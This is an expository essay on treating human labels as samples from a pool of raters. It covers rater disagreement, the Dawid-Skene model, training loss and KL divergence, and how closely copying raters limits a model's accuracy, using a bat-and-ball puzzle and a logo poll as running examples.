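# Human labels as samples of what people answer, and how to judge models trained on them

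## Where human labels come from and what they record

In supervised learning, a form of machine learning, a program learns to answer new inputs from a collection of inputs that already have answers. Dataset makers often recruit people to supply those answers, in many cases through websites that offer small tasks for pay. Each input they give these people is an *item*, such as a photograph, a sentence, a quiz question, or a pair of chatbot replies. A person who answers items is a *rater* (other texts use "annotator" or "labeller"), and one rater's answer to one item is a *label*.

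Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected labels this way for 10,000 photographs, each 32 pixels wide and rather blurry. They recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid jobs. Each person labelled 200 pictures by clicking one of ten words, such as "cat", "deer" or "truck". The job took about fifteen minutes and paid $1.50. The researchers included an obvious picture every twenty trials to check that people were paying attention, and excluded the 14 people who scored below 75 per cent on these. That left 511,400 labels, about 51 per picture.

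Language models are also trained on human labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a model meant to follow written instructions. The contractors wrote sample answers to users' prompts and compared answers that models had written. In the comparisons, an item is a prompt with its candidate answers, and the label is the rater's preference.

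### Policies, truth and utility

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each item, the probability of each possible answer. The definition is deliberately broad and includes a person who flips a coin to label each picture "cat" or "dog", a pocket calculator that gives one answer to each problem with probability 1, and a trained model.

The *human policy*, written h(y|x), is the probability that a rater drawn from a stated pool, under stated instructions, gives answer y to item x. If 70 per cent of the pool would call a blurred picture a cat, then h(cat | picture) = 0.7. This probability describes the pool as a whole, and an individual rater need not have a 70 per cent chance of answering "cat".

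This is also what a model learns when it trains on the labels in the usual way. The model takes an item and returns a probability for each answer. The training program then adjusts it so that the label on file would have been a little more probable. Where raters gave different labels to the same picture, the adjustments pull in different directions, and they balance when the model's probabilities match the raters' shares. In symbols, the usual penalty for a label y is −log p(y|x), where p is the model's policy. Peterson and colleagues write the expected penalty on an item as

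−Σ h(y|x) log p(y|x),

with the sum running over the possible answers. It is a standard result that this quantity is smallest when p equals h. A real model falls short of that, because it has limited data and has to guess about items it never saw, but h is where the training pushes it.

*Ground truth* is the correct answer to an item, where one exists independently of what the raters say. The capital of Italy is Rome, however many people answer Milan. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, contrasts the question of Italy's capital with "Is this comment toxic?", where assuming a single true answer often makes no sense. Judgements about the quality of a text tend to be more like the second question. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early attempt to train language models on people's choices between texts, acknowledges that its items lack an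 "unambiguous ground truth". When its authors chose among four texts, they agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random picking.

A *gold label* is the single answer that a dataset records as correct, often the raters' majority vote. If seven raters out of ten call a picture a cat, the gold label is "cat". Dataset makers have long treated gold labels as ground truth. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a paper on detecting sexism in Arabic dialects, describes the traditional assumption that every item has one correct label and that disagreement is noise for aggregation to remove. But datasets differ in how they turn many answers into one. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counted 48 that used a simple majority, 27 that called in extra raters from outside the original pool, eight that settled disputes in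 meetings and nine that dropped the disputed items. The same answers could produce a different gold label, or none, depending on the method.

Sometimes the result is a label that most raters did not give. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* describes an example from GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments that raters tagged with emotions. Five raters gave the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" five different sets of tags. The dataset's makers kept any tag that at least two raters had chosen. Only "approval" qualified, and three of the five raters had not chosen it.

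*Utility*, written u(x,y), is how good answer y to item x is for the purpose at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a geography quiz, the correct answer has utility 1 and every other answer has utility 0. For other purposes, answers can have values in between. If a car has to brake for animals, "horse" is nearly as useful an answer to a picture of a deer as "deer" is, so its utility is perhaps 0.9, while "ship" has utility 0. A file of ordinary labels contains only items and the answers people gave, so it doesn't include these utilities.

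### One label is one draw from a mixture

The human policy is an average over people, each of whom has a policy of their own. Write h_i(y|x) for the probability that rater i gives answer y to item x. For a pool of N raters, each equally likely to receive the item,

h(y|x) = (1/N) Σ h_i(y|x),

where the sum runs over the raters i = 1 to N. Statisticians call such an average a mixture. A label comes out of it in two steps: chance picks a rater, and then that rater gives one answer out of the several he or she might have given. So one label is one draw from h(y|x).

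People do not always give the same answer when asked the same question again, so even one person can have a spread of answers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a kind of measurement and indexes each label by rater, item and occasion. In one of its illustrations, a rater judges it true that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then judges the same claim false the second time. Fatigue or a noisy room can cause such a change.

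Different pools of people can give the same average. Suppose the pool for the blurred picture has ten members. Four always say "cat", two always say "dog", and four say "cat" three times in four. Then h(cat | picture) = (4 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 4 × 0.75) / 10 = 0.7. Ten people who each say "cat" seven times in ten also give 0.7, as do seven who always say "cat" and three who always say "dog". If each person answers only once, no number of labels is enough to tell these pools apart.

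Real projects seldom divide the work evenly, so the 1/N in the formula becomes a weight w_i that is larger for raters who do more of it. For the model in *WebGPT* (2021), which looks things up on the web before it answers, 56 contractors supplied the data, and the top five provided around half. Each of those five contributes about a tenth of the mixture on average, and each of the other 51 about a hundredth. The data therefore reflect, to a fair degree, what those five people answer.

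The definition of h also includes a stated pool because different pools can have different policies. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had each compared the same pairs of chatbot answers. On 2,885 items, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowd's label differed from the experts' on 23.6 per cent of these items. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2 per cent of the items, and the remaining differences involved ties.

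Some of that gap is probably due to chance. If a single pool splits 60 to 40 between two answers to an item, and two pairs of raters are drawn from it, the pairs will choose opposite answers in 43 per cent of the draws where both pairs agree internally. Another of Jha's measurements is better evidence of a real difference. Three language models judging the same comparisons all matched the crowd more often than they matched the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, which would be hard to explain if the crowd and the experts shared one policy.

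### Many raters per item, or one

With 50 or 100 labels on an item, the share of each answer is a fair estimate of the human policy, but few datasets have that many. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) describes DICES-350 as rare because all 123 of its raters judged all 350 of its conversations. According to the paper, dataset creators commonly gather three to five labels per item and merge them into one before releasing the data.

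Five labels are a small sample. If 60 per cent of a pool of raters would give a certain answer, that answer will get a majority among five raters drawn at random only 68 per cent of the time. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected larger samples. Their raters read a short context and a statement, and marked the statement as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The study took items from two well-known collections on which only three of the five original raters had backed the majority label, and gathered 100 new labels for each. The majority label changed on 25 per cent of these items from one collection and 32 per cent from the other, which is about 4 and 5 per cent of the full collections.

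One of those items describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the first five raters marked the statement that she is listening to music as definitely correct, but 93 of the later hundred chose "neither". Such a case can occur by chance in a collection of ten thousand items, though a difference in raters or instructions would also explain it. On another item, about a person gliding under a parachute, the hundred raters split exactly 50 to 50, which a dataset with one gold label per item cannot record.

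Language model datasets commonly have a single rater per item. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) explains that collecting one label per comparison allows the most comparisons to be labelled. In the same paper, taking the most frequent answer from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. For InstructGPT, most comparisons also had only one contractor's label, to save money, although the contractors agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time.

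When each item has only one label, the data don't show how much raters would disagree about it. A comparison on which nine in ten raters would prefer the first answer gets a single label, and so does one on which raters would split evenly. A model can still learn part of this variation. If a thousand similar questions each go to a different rater, their labels will vary roughly as a thousand labels on one question would, and a model that treats the questions alike will learn the proportion of raters who give each answer. But nobody can check the result item by item, because no item has a second label to compare with the first.

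### The puzzle and the poll

Two small examples will serve from here on. Their numbers are invented.

The first example is a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents. If the ball costs b dollars, the bat costs b + 1, so 2b + 1 = 1.10 and b = 0.05. Most people want to say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Suppose 100 people answer, and 60 say 10 cents, 35 say 5 cents and 5 say something else.

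The second is a poll. A company shows 100 people three designs for its logo and asks each person to pick a favourite. Sixty choose logo A, 35 choose B and 5 choose C.

| People out of 100 | The puzzle | The poll |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 cents | logo A |
| 35 | 5 cents (correct) | logo B |
| 5 | something else | logo C |

*The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018) traces this well-known puzzle to a paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who found that most people get it wrong. How many do depends on who answers and how the question is asked. *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) summarises later experiments by Andrew Meyer and Frederick. In one comparison, 13 per cent of people answered correctly with no warning and 23 per cent did after reading that many people miss the problem. When the experimenters made the price difference between bat and ball smaller,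 the rate rose from 14 to 57 per cent. Even when they told people to enter the correct answer, only 77 per cent did so. Because there is no single human policy for this puzzle, any description of h has to specify the pool of people and the instructions they were given.

Replacing the answers in both files with the letters A, B and C makes the files identical, each with a hundred labels split 60, 35 and 5. The counts don't show that one file concerns a question with a correct answer, or that the correct answer came second. We know that only from doing the arithmetic. Recruiting more raters wouldn't help, because ten thousand people from the same pool would only give a more precise estimate of the 60 per cent. A majority vote would make the wrong answer, "10 cents", the gold label for the puzzle. In the poll, it would correctly record logo A as the most popular choice but leave out the 40 people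 who preferred something else.

A model trained well on either file will learn to give the three answers with probabilities of about 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. We still have to decide whether that counts as success.

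## What it means when raters disagree

The puzzle and the poll have the same split, but the 60 people who answered "10 cents" made a mistake and the 60 who chose logo A did not. Someone who wants only correct answers to the puzzle has good reason to remove the majority's answer. Removing the majority's answer from the poll would discard the preferences the company paid to learn about. So anyone deciding how to handle differing labels first needs some idea of why people disagreed.

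### Four causes, and tests that separate them

A *slip* is an answer the rater would take back if they noticed it, such as a click on "truck" by someone who meant "cat". A *hard item* has a correct answer that some raters fail to find, as in the puzzle. An *ambiguous item* can be read in more than one way, and raters answer according to their reading. Sometimes raters understand the item but hold *different views*, as people choosing a logo do.

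Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that ambiguity can lie in the item or in the question about it. A blurred photograph may not contain enough information to settle what it shows. A badly worded question leaves people unsure what they are supposed to judge. Rewriting the question helps only when the wording is the problem.

Each cause leads us to expect something different when the procedure changes:

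| Cause | Ask the same rater again | Allow more time | Clarify the instructions | Recruit from another pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The stray answer usually disappears | Fewer slips, if haste caused them | Little change | Little change, unless the new raters are more careful |
| Hard item | Raters guess differently, or repeat the mistake | Spread shrinks if raters can work out the answer | Little change, unless the instructions warn of a trap | Spread shrinks around the correct answer if the new raters are more skilled |
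| Ambiguous item | Some raters switch readings | Little change | Spread shrinks if the wording was at fault | Shares move if the new raters favour another reading |
| Different views | Raters mostly repeat their answers | Little change | Little change | Shares move, and the spread may shrink or grow |

These expectations come from reasoning, and no single column is enough to show why raters disagree. Someone who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer every time, just as someone who likes logo B will keep choosing it. Letting them look things up would change the first person's answer but probably not the second's.

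Asking people again does solve one problem, which is that very different pools can produce the same average. Take a question with two answers, "cat" and "dog". Let h_i be the probability that rater i says "cat", and h the average over the pool. The variance of a single label then splits into two parts:

h(1 − h) = average of h_i(1 − h_i) + variance of h_i across raters.

The average on the right measures how inconsistent individual people are, and the variance measures how much they differ from each other. If everyone answers twice, without relying on memory of the first answer, rater i will change their answer with probability 2h_i(1 − h_i). In all three of the earlier pools, 70 per cent of labels are "cat", but we'd expect different numbers of people to change their answer. Where ten people each say "cat" seven times in ten, we'd expect 42 per cent to change. Where seven people always say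 "cat" and three always say "dog", we'd expect no changes. In the mixed pool, where only four of the ten ever vary their answer, we'd expect 15 per cent to change. Asking everyone twice can therefore distinguish pools that would look the same if each person answered once, however many people answered, but it can't show whether someone who answers consistently is expressing an opinion or repeating a mistake.

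An easier but weaker substitute is to ask people how sure they are. Ying and colleagues did this and found that, on some items about irony and imaginary worlds, participants clustered at opposite ends of the scale with high confidence. One such item was the remark "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one." Slips and guesses would not usually produce that pattern, though confident people can be wrong.

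### Labels as noisy readings of one hidden truth

One long-standing approach treats all disagreement as error. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records, where different doctors may record different histories from the same patient. They wanted to estimate how often each observer is wrong without knowing the true answers.

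In their model, each item has one true answer that nobody sees, and each rater has a table of error rates. A row of the table stands for a possible truth, and its entries are the probabilities of the labels the rater might then give. For example, a rater shown a cat might say "cat" 90 per cent of the time and "dog" 10 per cent, but when shown a dog might say "dog" only 70 per cent of the time. Write π_k for the share of items whose true answer is k, and θ_j(y|k) for the probability that rater j gives label y when the truth is k. Bayes's rule then combines the labels on an item:

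P(truth = k | labels) ∝ π_k × θ_1(y_1|k) × θ_2(y_2|k) × …

Suppose an item's two possible answers, A and B, are equally likely before anyone labels it. A rater who is right 90 per cent of the time says B, and two raters who are each right 60 per cent of the time say A. The first rater's label gives odds of 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1, for B. Each of the other labels gives odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, for A, and multiplying these gives 2.25 to 1. The combined odds for B are therefore 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, so B has an 80 per cent chance of being correct, even though a majority vote would pick A.

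*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through a similar case. Two of three raters choose category 1, but the model gives that category a probability of only 11 per cent, partly because only a fifth of the items in the example belong to it. If half the items did, the probability would still be only 34 per cent, so the raters' error rates alone are enough to overturn the vote.

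The error rates are unknown at the start, so Dawid and Skene use the EM algorithm to estimate them together with the true answers. The algorithm can start from a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority votes. It compares each rater's labels with that guess to fill in the rater's table of error rates, then uses the tables to recalculate the probable true answers. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

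This looks circular, but agreement between raters really does contain information about their accuracy. Suppose that rater j is right with probability p_j whichever answer is true, and that raters make their errors independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If A_jk is the proportion of items on which raters j and k agree, then

2A_jk − 1 = (2p_j − 1)(2p_k − 1).

In the example, rater 1, the better rater, should agree with each of the others on 58 per cent of items, and the other two should agree with each other on 52 per cent. Someone who knows only these agreement rates can work out rater 1's accuracy, p_1, without an answer key, because (2p_1 − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which gives p_1 = 0.9. The equation also has a second solution, p_1 = 0.1, in which all three raters are usually wrong. To rule it out, we have to assume that raters are right more often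 than not.

Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to word meanings. For each of 45 words, up to 25 crowd workers read a sentence containing the word and chose its dictionary sense. Most of the labels had a high estimated certainty, including many for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. The crowd's labels also cost less than half as much as the trained annotators' labels. But the certainty is a probability calculated from the model, so it is reliable only to the extent that the model's assumptions are correct.

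### When raters share an error

The assumption most likely to cause trouble is that raters err independently. If the two weaker of the three raters used the same rule of thumb, they would always make the same mistakes. They would still be right only 60 per cent of the time, but they would agree with each other on every item, so the calculation above would put their accuracy at 100 per cent and the better rater's at 58 per cent. Medical researchers face the same problem when two diagnostic tests fail on the same patients. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied how this affects the estimates.

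The puzzle is an extreme case. Suppose each person finds the price of the ball with probability 0.6 and gives each of the two other answers with probability 0.2. Each "10 cents" label then triples the odds of 10 cents over 5 cents, and each "5 cents" label divides them by three. With 60 labels against 35, the odds are 3²⁵ to 1, or about 850 billion to one, in favour of the wrong answer. This calculation treats the 60 wrong answers as independent, but the 60 people probably all fell for the same tempting subtraction.

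The tables of error rates could in principle describe what happened, by giving a high probability to the answer "10 cents" when the truth is 5 cents. But a solution in which 10 cents is true and the majority is right would fit the labels equally well. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, discuss this pair of solutions for questions with two answers. They normally keep only the one in which raters do better than guessing. That is sensible for most data, but it would exclude the correct solution for a file containing only trick questions.

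The method can beat a majority vote on the puzzle, provided that the people who solve it are also more accurate on other questions. If the same hundred people had also answered many ordinary questions, and the 35 who said 5 cents got 90 per cent of them right while the 60 got only 60 per cent right, the model would give the labels of the 35 enough extra weight to choose 5 cents.

The model's other assumptions do not always hold on real data either. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, examined seven crowdsourced datasets with known answers. They found strong evidence against a simpler assumption, common in theoretical work, that each worker has a single accuracy for all items. When workers looked for a certain kind of bird in photographs, the median gap between a worker's accuracy on pictures with the bird and on pictures without it was 41 percentage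 points. Dawid and Skene's tables allow for such a gap, but their model also implies that items with the same true answer are equally hard for a given worker. The bird data and most of the other datasets contradicted that, though one about the order of two events did not.

Han and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from dental X-rays, which five dentists had checked for early decay with surprisingly little agreement. The researchers fitted the Dawid and Skene model and used it to generate artificial labels, but these didn't reproduce the patterns in the real labels. The fit became acceptable once the model included a difficulty for each item. In the simplest such model, the logarithm of the odds that a rater labels an item correctly is the rater's ability minus the item's difficulty.

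Adding difficulty to the model explains raters' errors better, but it still assumes that each item has a correct answer. If either model were run on polls asking which logo people prefer, it would return a "correct" logo for each poll.

### Variation as something to keep

Plank rejects that assumption for much of language. She calls plausible differences between labels *human label variation* and prefers this term to "disagreement", which implies that the views involved cannot all be right. Labels can vary because a text is ambiguous, a rater is uncertain, raters hold different opinions, or a question has several correct answers. She still counts slips of attention as errors.

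She divides methods into those that resolve variation and those that embrace it. Researchers who want to resolve it merge the labels into one or discard items with low agreement. She objects that discarding items wastes data, and cites evidence that it can also produce worse models. Researchers who embrace variation train on the separate labels, or on the share of raters behind each answer, sometimes together with a gold label. To make this possible, she asks dataset makers to release every rater's labels, with information about the raters and how they did the labelling.

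She bases part of her case on datasets with many raters per item. She reports that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), who studied whether people think one sentence follows from another, found plausible variation in at least 20 per cent of their data. The ChaosNLI dataset provides little evidence of how common such variation is, because Nie, Zhou and Bansal built it from items that earlier raters had disagreed about.

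Peterson and colleagues' photograph labels, released as CIFAR-10H, avoid that problem because they cover a whole standard test set. Ying and colleagues report that image classifiers trained on the share of people who gave each answer coped better with unfamiliar kinds of picture than those trained on majority labels, and were harder to fool with deliberately altered pictures. This is good evidence that the spread of answers contains something useful, but it doesn't show that the pictures had several right answers. A blurry animal may simply be a deer, even if a 60 to 40 split between "deer" and "horse" correctly records that it looks rather like a horse.

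Plank's position is hard to apply because it requires deciding which variation is plausible. She acknowledges that separating errors from meaningful differences is an open problem that researchers have largely overlooked. The share of raters who give an answer doesn't settle this, since many people can give a wrong answer, such as "10 cents" for the price of the ball. So we need to know what the question was to choose between her view and Dawid and Skene's.

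### Gold labels and photographs put to new raters

If gold labels record what most people answer, new raters should mostly reproduce them. Ying and colleagues tested this on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI systems. The questions covered topics such as irony, moral permissibility and what a character in a story believes, and each had a single gold label. The researchers drew 30 items from each benchmark and recruited 117 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants. Participants rated the answers on sliders from 0 to 100. A response to a yes-or-no question matched the gold label if the slider was on the same side of the midpoint. For most questions with several options, a response matched if the gold option had the highest rating.

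Over 2,685 trials, average agreement with the gold labels across the nine tasks was 69.7 per cent. It was highest, at 88 per cent, for simple ethical questions and lowest, at 45 per cent, for judging whether a remark is supportive. The lowest figure is poor but above chance, which is 33 per cent by the paper's own rule because the task had three possible labels (unsupportive, neutral and supportive). The paper puts chance at 50 per cent for this task and so describes the result as worse than chance.

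One of the remarks was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." Its gold label is "unsupportive", yet participants gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive. They saw only that sentence, and someone who had read the surrounding conversation might well judge it differently. The gold label could also be a mistake. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody asked the participants again or gave them more context. It also had only about ten responses per item on average, and about four for stories about ambiguous social situations. The results are strong evidence that these gold labels are a poor substitute for people's answers, but much weaker evidence about why the two differ.

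If people disagree because they lack information, supplying it should reduce the disagreement. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sentences that describe a scene, each paired with a statement about it. Raters marked the statement as definitely true, definitely false or undecided. The descriptions were originally photo captions, so the researchers could replace each one with its photograph. The same five people judged both versions of each of 225 items, always starting with the text.

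The photographs didn't reduce disagreement overall. Disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. One caption mentioned only a man, a gun and a dog, and all five raters were undecided about the statement that a hunter was posing with his dog. When they saw the photograph, two were still undecided, two marked the statement false, and one marked it true. One rater who marked it false thought the man was clearly shooting rather than posing, while the rater who marked it true had focused on the hunting.

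The overall result is a little less surprising given how often the raters agreed at the start. They had been unanimous about the text of 105 items, so disagreement on those items could only stay the same or grow. Disagreement fell on just over half of the other 120. Some of that drop would probably have happened without any photographs, because a panel that is unusually divided by chance will tend to be less divided the second time. The study didn't include a group that judged the same text twice, which would have shown how much.

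The raters also gave a reason for each label and a confidence score from 1 to 6. Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of reasons and found 157 in which a rater had kept the same label but changed the reason. So raters who all choose the same label may still have read the item differently. Average confidence was 4.7 on texts that split the raters three to two and 5.4 on unanimous ones, so people on a divided panel were somewhat less sure of themselves but don't seem to have been guessing.

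### A different pool is a different target

Other raters might have split differently over the hunter. Riedler and colleagues recruited 22 people and removed one for poor work. Fourteen of the recruits were first-year master's students in computer science, three had helped write the paper, and most were not native speakers of English.

In *Threading the Needle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in 15 items that appear in four datasets, each with its own group of raters. When they compared the datasets in pairs, the share of raters choosing each answer was identical in only 2.2 per cent of comparisons, and the answers ranked in the same order of popularity in 43.3 per cent. The low rate of identical shares is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because one dataset had four raters per item and another had five, and panels of those sizes can only produce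 identical shares when both are unanimous. With so few raters, chance can also change the order of the answers. The comparison of crowdworkers and experts in the previous section is better evidence that pools of raters really differ.

Payment affects who joins a pool. Burrell and Schoenebeck cite research by Yin and colleagues (2016), who found that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk tell one another about enjoyable and well-paid jobs, so the people who take a job are not a random sample of the site's workers. The photograph labellers earned the equivalent of $6 an hour and Ying and colleagues' participants earned $15. Neither study varied the rate, so we don't know how much it affected the answers. Instructions also affect the answers, as the warnings about the bat-and-ball problem showed. In full, the human policy is h(y | x, pool, instructions, payment), and we can shorten this to h(y |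 x) only while the pool, instructions and payment stay fixed.

The puzzle shows how much recruitment alone can do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a quarter of the labels come from mathematics students and the rest from other people:

| Answer | Mathematics students | Other people | Pool with 25% students | Pool with 50% students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 15% | 75% | 60% | 45% |
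| 5 cents (correct) | 80% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Something else | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the project then advertises at a university and students come to supply half the labels, the most common answer changes from 10 cents to 5 cents, although nobody has changed their mind. A model that exactly matched the original pool would now say "10 cents" 15 percentage points more often than the new pool does.

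## Why copying people and answering well are different achievements

The training penalty depends only on how well the model predicts the rater's answer, not on whether that answer is good. A model can therefore have the lowest possible penalty and still get the puzzle wrong 65 per cent of the time.

### The quantity that training lowers

From here on, the model's policy is q(y|x), and the training penalty for a label y, −log q(y|x), goes by its usual name of *log loss*. It grows without limit as the probability that the model gave the label approaches zero. The average log loss over all raters splits into two parts:

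−Σ h log q = −Σ h log h + Σ h log(h/q).

Here h and q are short for h(y|x) and q(y|x), and each sum runs over the possible answers. The first part is the *entropy* of h, which measures how spread out the raters' answers are. Training can't change it, because it doesn't depend on q. The second part is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, from h to q. It is never negative, because log t is at most t − 1 for any positive number t, and so

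−Σ h log(h/q) = Σ h log(q/h) ≤ Σ h(q/h − 1) = Σ q − Σ h ≤ 0.

Since log t equals t − 1 only when t is 1, the divergence is zero only when q equals h for every answer. The average log loss is therefore lowest when the model copies the raters exactly, and its value is then the entropy.

The puzzle's answers split 60, 35 and 5 per cent, which gives an entropy of 0.824 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). No model can have a lower expected log loss on new labels from the same pool. A model that gives each of the three answers a probability of one third has a log loss of 1.099. A model that gives 99 per cent to the correct answer, "5 cents", and half a per cent to each of the others has a log loss of 3.45, so further training on these labels would push it away from the correct answer.

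Log loss alone doesn't show how well a model copies people. A loss of 0.9 could come from a nearly perfect copy of raters who often disagree, or from a poor copy of raters who almost always agree. We can estimate the entropy of the raters' labels and subtract it from the loss if we have many labels per item, but not if we have only one.

Merging the labels before training changes the target. If a dataset's makers replace the hundred answers to the puzzle with the majority's answer, log loss is lowest for a model that answers "10 cents" every time. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained classifiers either on majority labels or on the full shares of raters behind each answer. Training on the shares reduced the KL divergence on new items by 32 per cent for photographs, 16 per cent for judgements of politeness and 13 per cent for pairs of sentences.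 (These average about 20 per cent, though the paper's abstract gives the average as 32.)

Singh and colleagues also argue that swapping h and q in the KL divergence would make a model settle on the most common answer. That can happen when the model cannot represent the raters' split. Otherwise, both versions have the same minimum, since both are zero when q equals h.

### Estimating the shares from one label per item

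The derivation still holds when each item has only one label, because that label is a draw from h, so the penalty on average equals the one computed from h itself. The model then has to estimate the shares by combining similar items. If it gives the same probabilities to every item in a group, log loss is lowest when those probabilities equal the average of h over the group.

That average can be wrong for every item in the group. For example, 14 and 57 per cent of people correctly answered the two versions of the bat-and-ball problem, which differed in the price difference. A model that treated the versions alike, and saw equal numbers of each, would learn a rate of about 35 per cent for both. Its average over all items would be exactly right, but its rate for each item would be off by more than 20 percentage points.

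To measure errors on individual items, we need many labels per item and a measure of distance. The *total variation distance* between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. If a model gives the puzzle's three answers with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, its distance from the raters' probabilities is 0.1.

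Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, applied this measure to a language model and to sentence pairs with a hundred labels each. They also used a popular test of *calibration*, which checks whether predictions made with 80 per cent confidence match the majority label 80 per cent of the time. A simple rescaling of the model's probabilities reduced the average error on that test from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the hundred raters fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The items came from a collection chosen for its disagreement, so the distance would probably be smaller on ordinary items. Still, the model looked well calibrated overall even though it was far from the raters on many individual items.

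### Sampling, the most common answer and the truth

Even a model that predicts h perfectly needs a rule for turning probabilities into answers. It could draw an answer at random according to h, as if picking a rater at random and giving that rater's answer, or it could always give the *mode*, the answer with the highest probability. A different model, one that learned from another source than these labels, might always give the correct answer.

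On the puzzle, these rules do very differently. If the model draws from h, it matches a new rater when both say "10 cents", both say "5 cents" or both say something else (treating "something else" as a single answer). The probability of a match is

0.60² + 0.35² + 0.05² = 0.485,

and the model is correct 35 per cent of the time. If it always gives the mode, it matches 60 per cent of new raters and is never correct. The model that always gives the correct answer matches only 35 per cent of them.

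Two raters drawn from the pool also agree with each other 48.5 per cent of the time, so the model that always gives "10 cents" agrees with raters more often than another rater does. The same is true of always giving the most common answer to any question on which people disagree and one answer leads. That strategy agrees with people as often as they give the leading answer, while the chance that two raters agree is a weighted average of all the answers' shares, which must be lower. A model's agreeing with people more than they agree with each other is therefore no evidence that it answers better than they do.

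The mode does much better when people's mistakes are scattered. Suppose raters work out 17 × 6 in their heads. Fifty-five per cent give the correct answer, 102, and 15 per cent give each of the wrong answers 62, 92 and 112.

| Rule | Puzzle: matches a new rater | Puzzle: correct | 17 × 6: matches a new rater | 17 × 6: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw an answer from h | 48.5% | 35% | 37% | 55% |
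| Always give the mode | 60% | 0% | 55% | 100% |
| Always give the correct answer | 35% | 100% | 55% | 100% |

For the multiplication, taking the mode removes every error. The correct answer doesn't need a majority. If 28 per cent of raters were right and three wrong answers had 24 per cent each, the mode would still be correct. This is one way a model can outperform everyone who contributed to its data. On the puzzle, where most people make the same mistake, taking the mode removes all the correct answers.

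However, a model's most probable answer isn't always the raters' most common one. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained a network to sort 50,000 small photographs into animals and objects, after changing each cat's label to "object" with a probability of 30 per cent. About 70 per cent of cats were still labelled "animal", so that was the best prediction for any cat. But they kept training the network until it reproduced every label, including the changed ones. On new photographs, it classified roughly 30 per cent of the cats as objects and got most other animals right, although it had been given no labels showing which animals were cats.

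A simpler program, which gives each new picture the label of the most similar picture in its data, shows how this can happen. For a new cat, the most similar picture will usually be another cat, whose label has a 30 per cent chance of being "object". The program always gives the same answer to the same picture, but across many new cats it answers "object" about 30 per cent of the time. Nakkiran and Bansal prove a version of their result for this method, and suspect that something similar happens in networks. A model that has memorised its labels in this way behaves like one drawing from h, even if we always take its top answer.

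### What closeness guarantees about value

*Closeness* is how little q differs from h, and total variation distance is one way to measure it. *Value* is the average utility of a model's answers. For a single item,

V(q) = Σ q(y|x) u(x,y),

and for many items it is the average of this quantity. We can measure closeness using only people's answers, but to calculate value we also need to know how good each answer is. If a correct answer to the puzzle has utility 1 and any other answer has utility 0, value is simply the probability of being correct, and the raters' value V(h) is 0.35.

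For single answers, closeness limits how much the two values can differ. Let D be the total variation distance between q and h on one item. The model gives some answers more often than the raters do and others less often. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, the total increase equals the total decrease, and each of them is D. The difference in value is

V(q) − V(h) = Σ (q − h)u.

The best case is that all the added probability goes to answers with utility 1 and all of it comes from answers with utility 0, which raises the value by D. The worst case is the reverse, which lowers it by D. Therefore

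|V(q) − V(h)| ≤ D.

Over many items, the same bound holds with D replaced by its average. The bound holds for every utility between 0 and 1, and no smaller bound holds for all of them, because for any q and h we can choose a utility that is 1 wherever the model puts more probability than people do and 0 elsewhere.

A model that always answers "5 cents" is at a distance of 0.65 from the raters, and its value is 0.65 higher than theirs. A model that always answers "10 cents" is at a distance of 0.40, and its value is 0.35 lower than theirs. The drop is slightly smaller than the bound of 0.40 because some of the probability moved to "10 cents" came from "something else", which also has no value.

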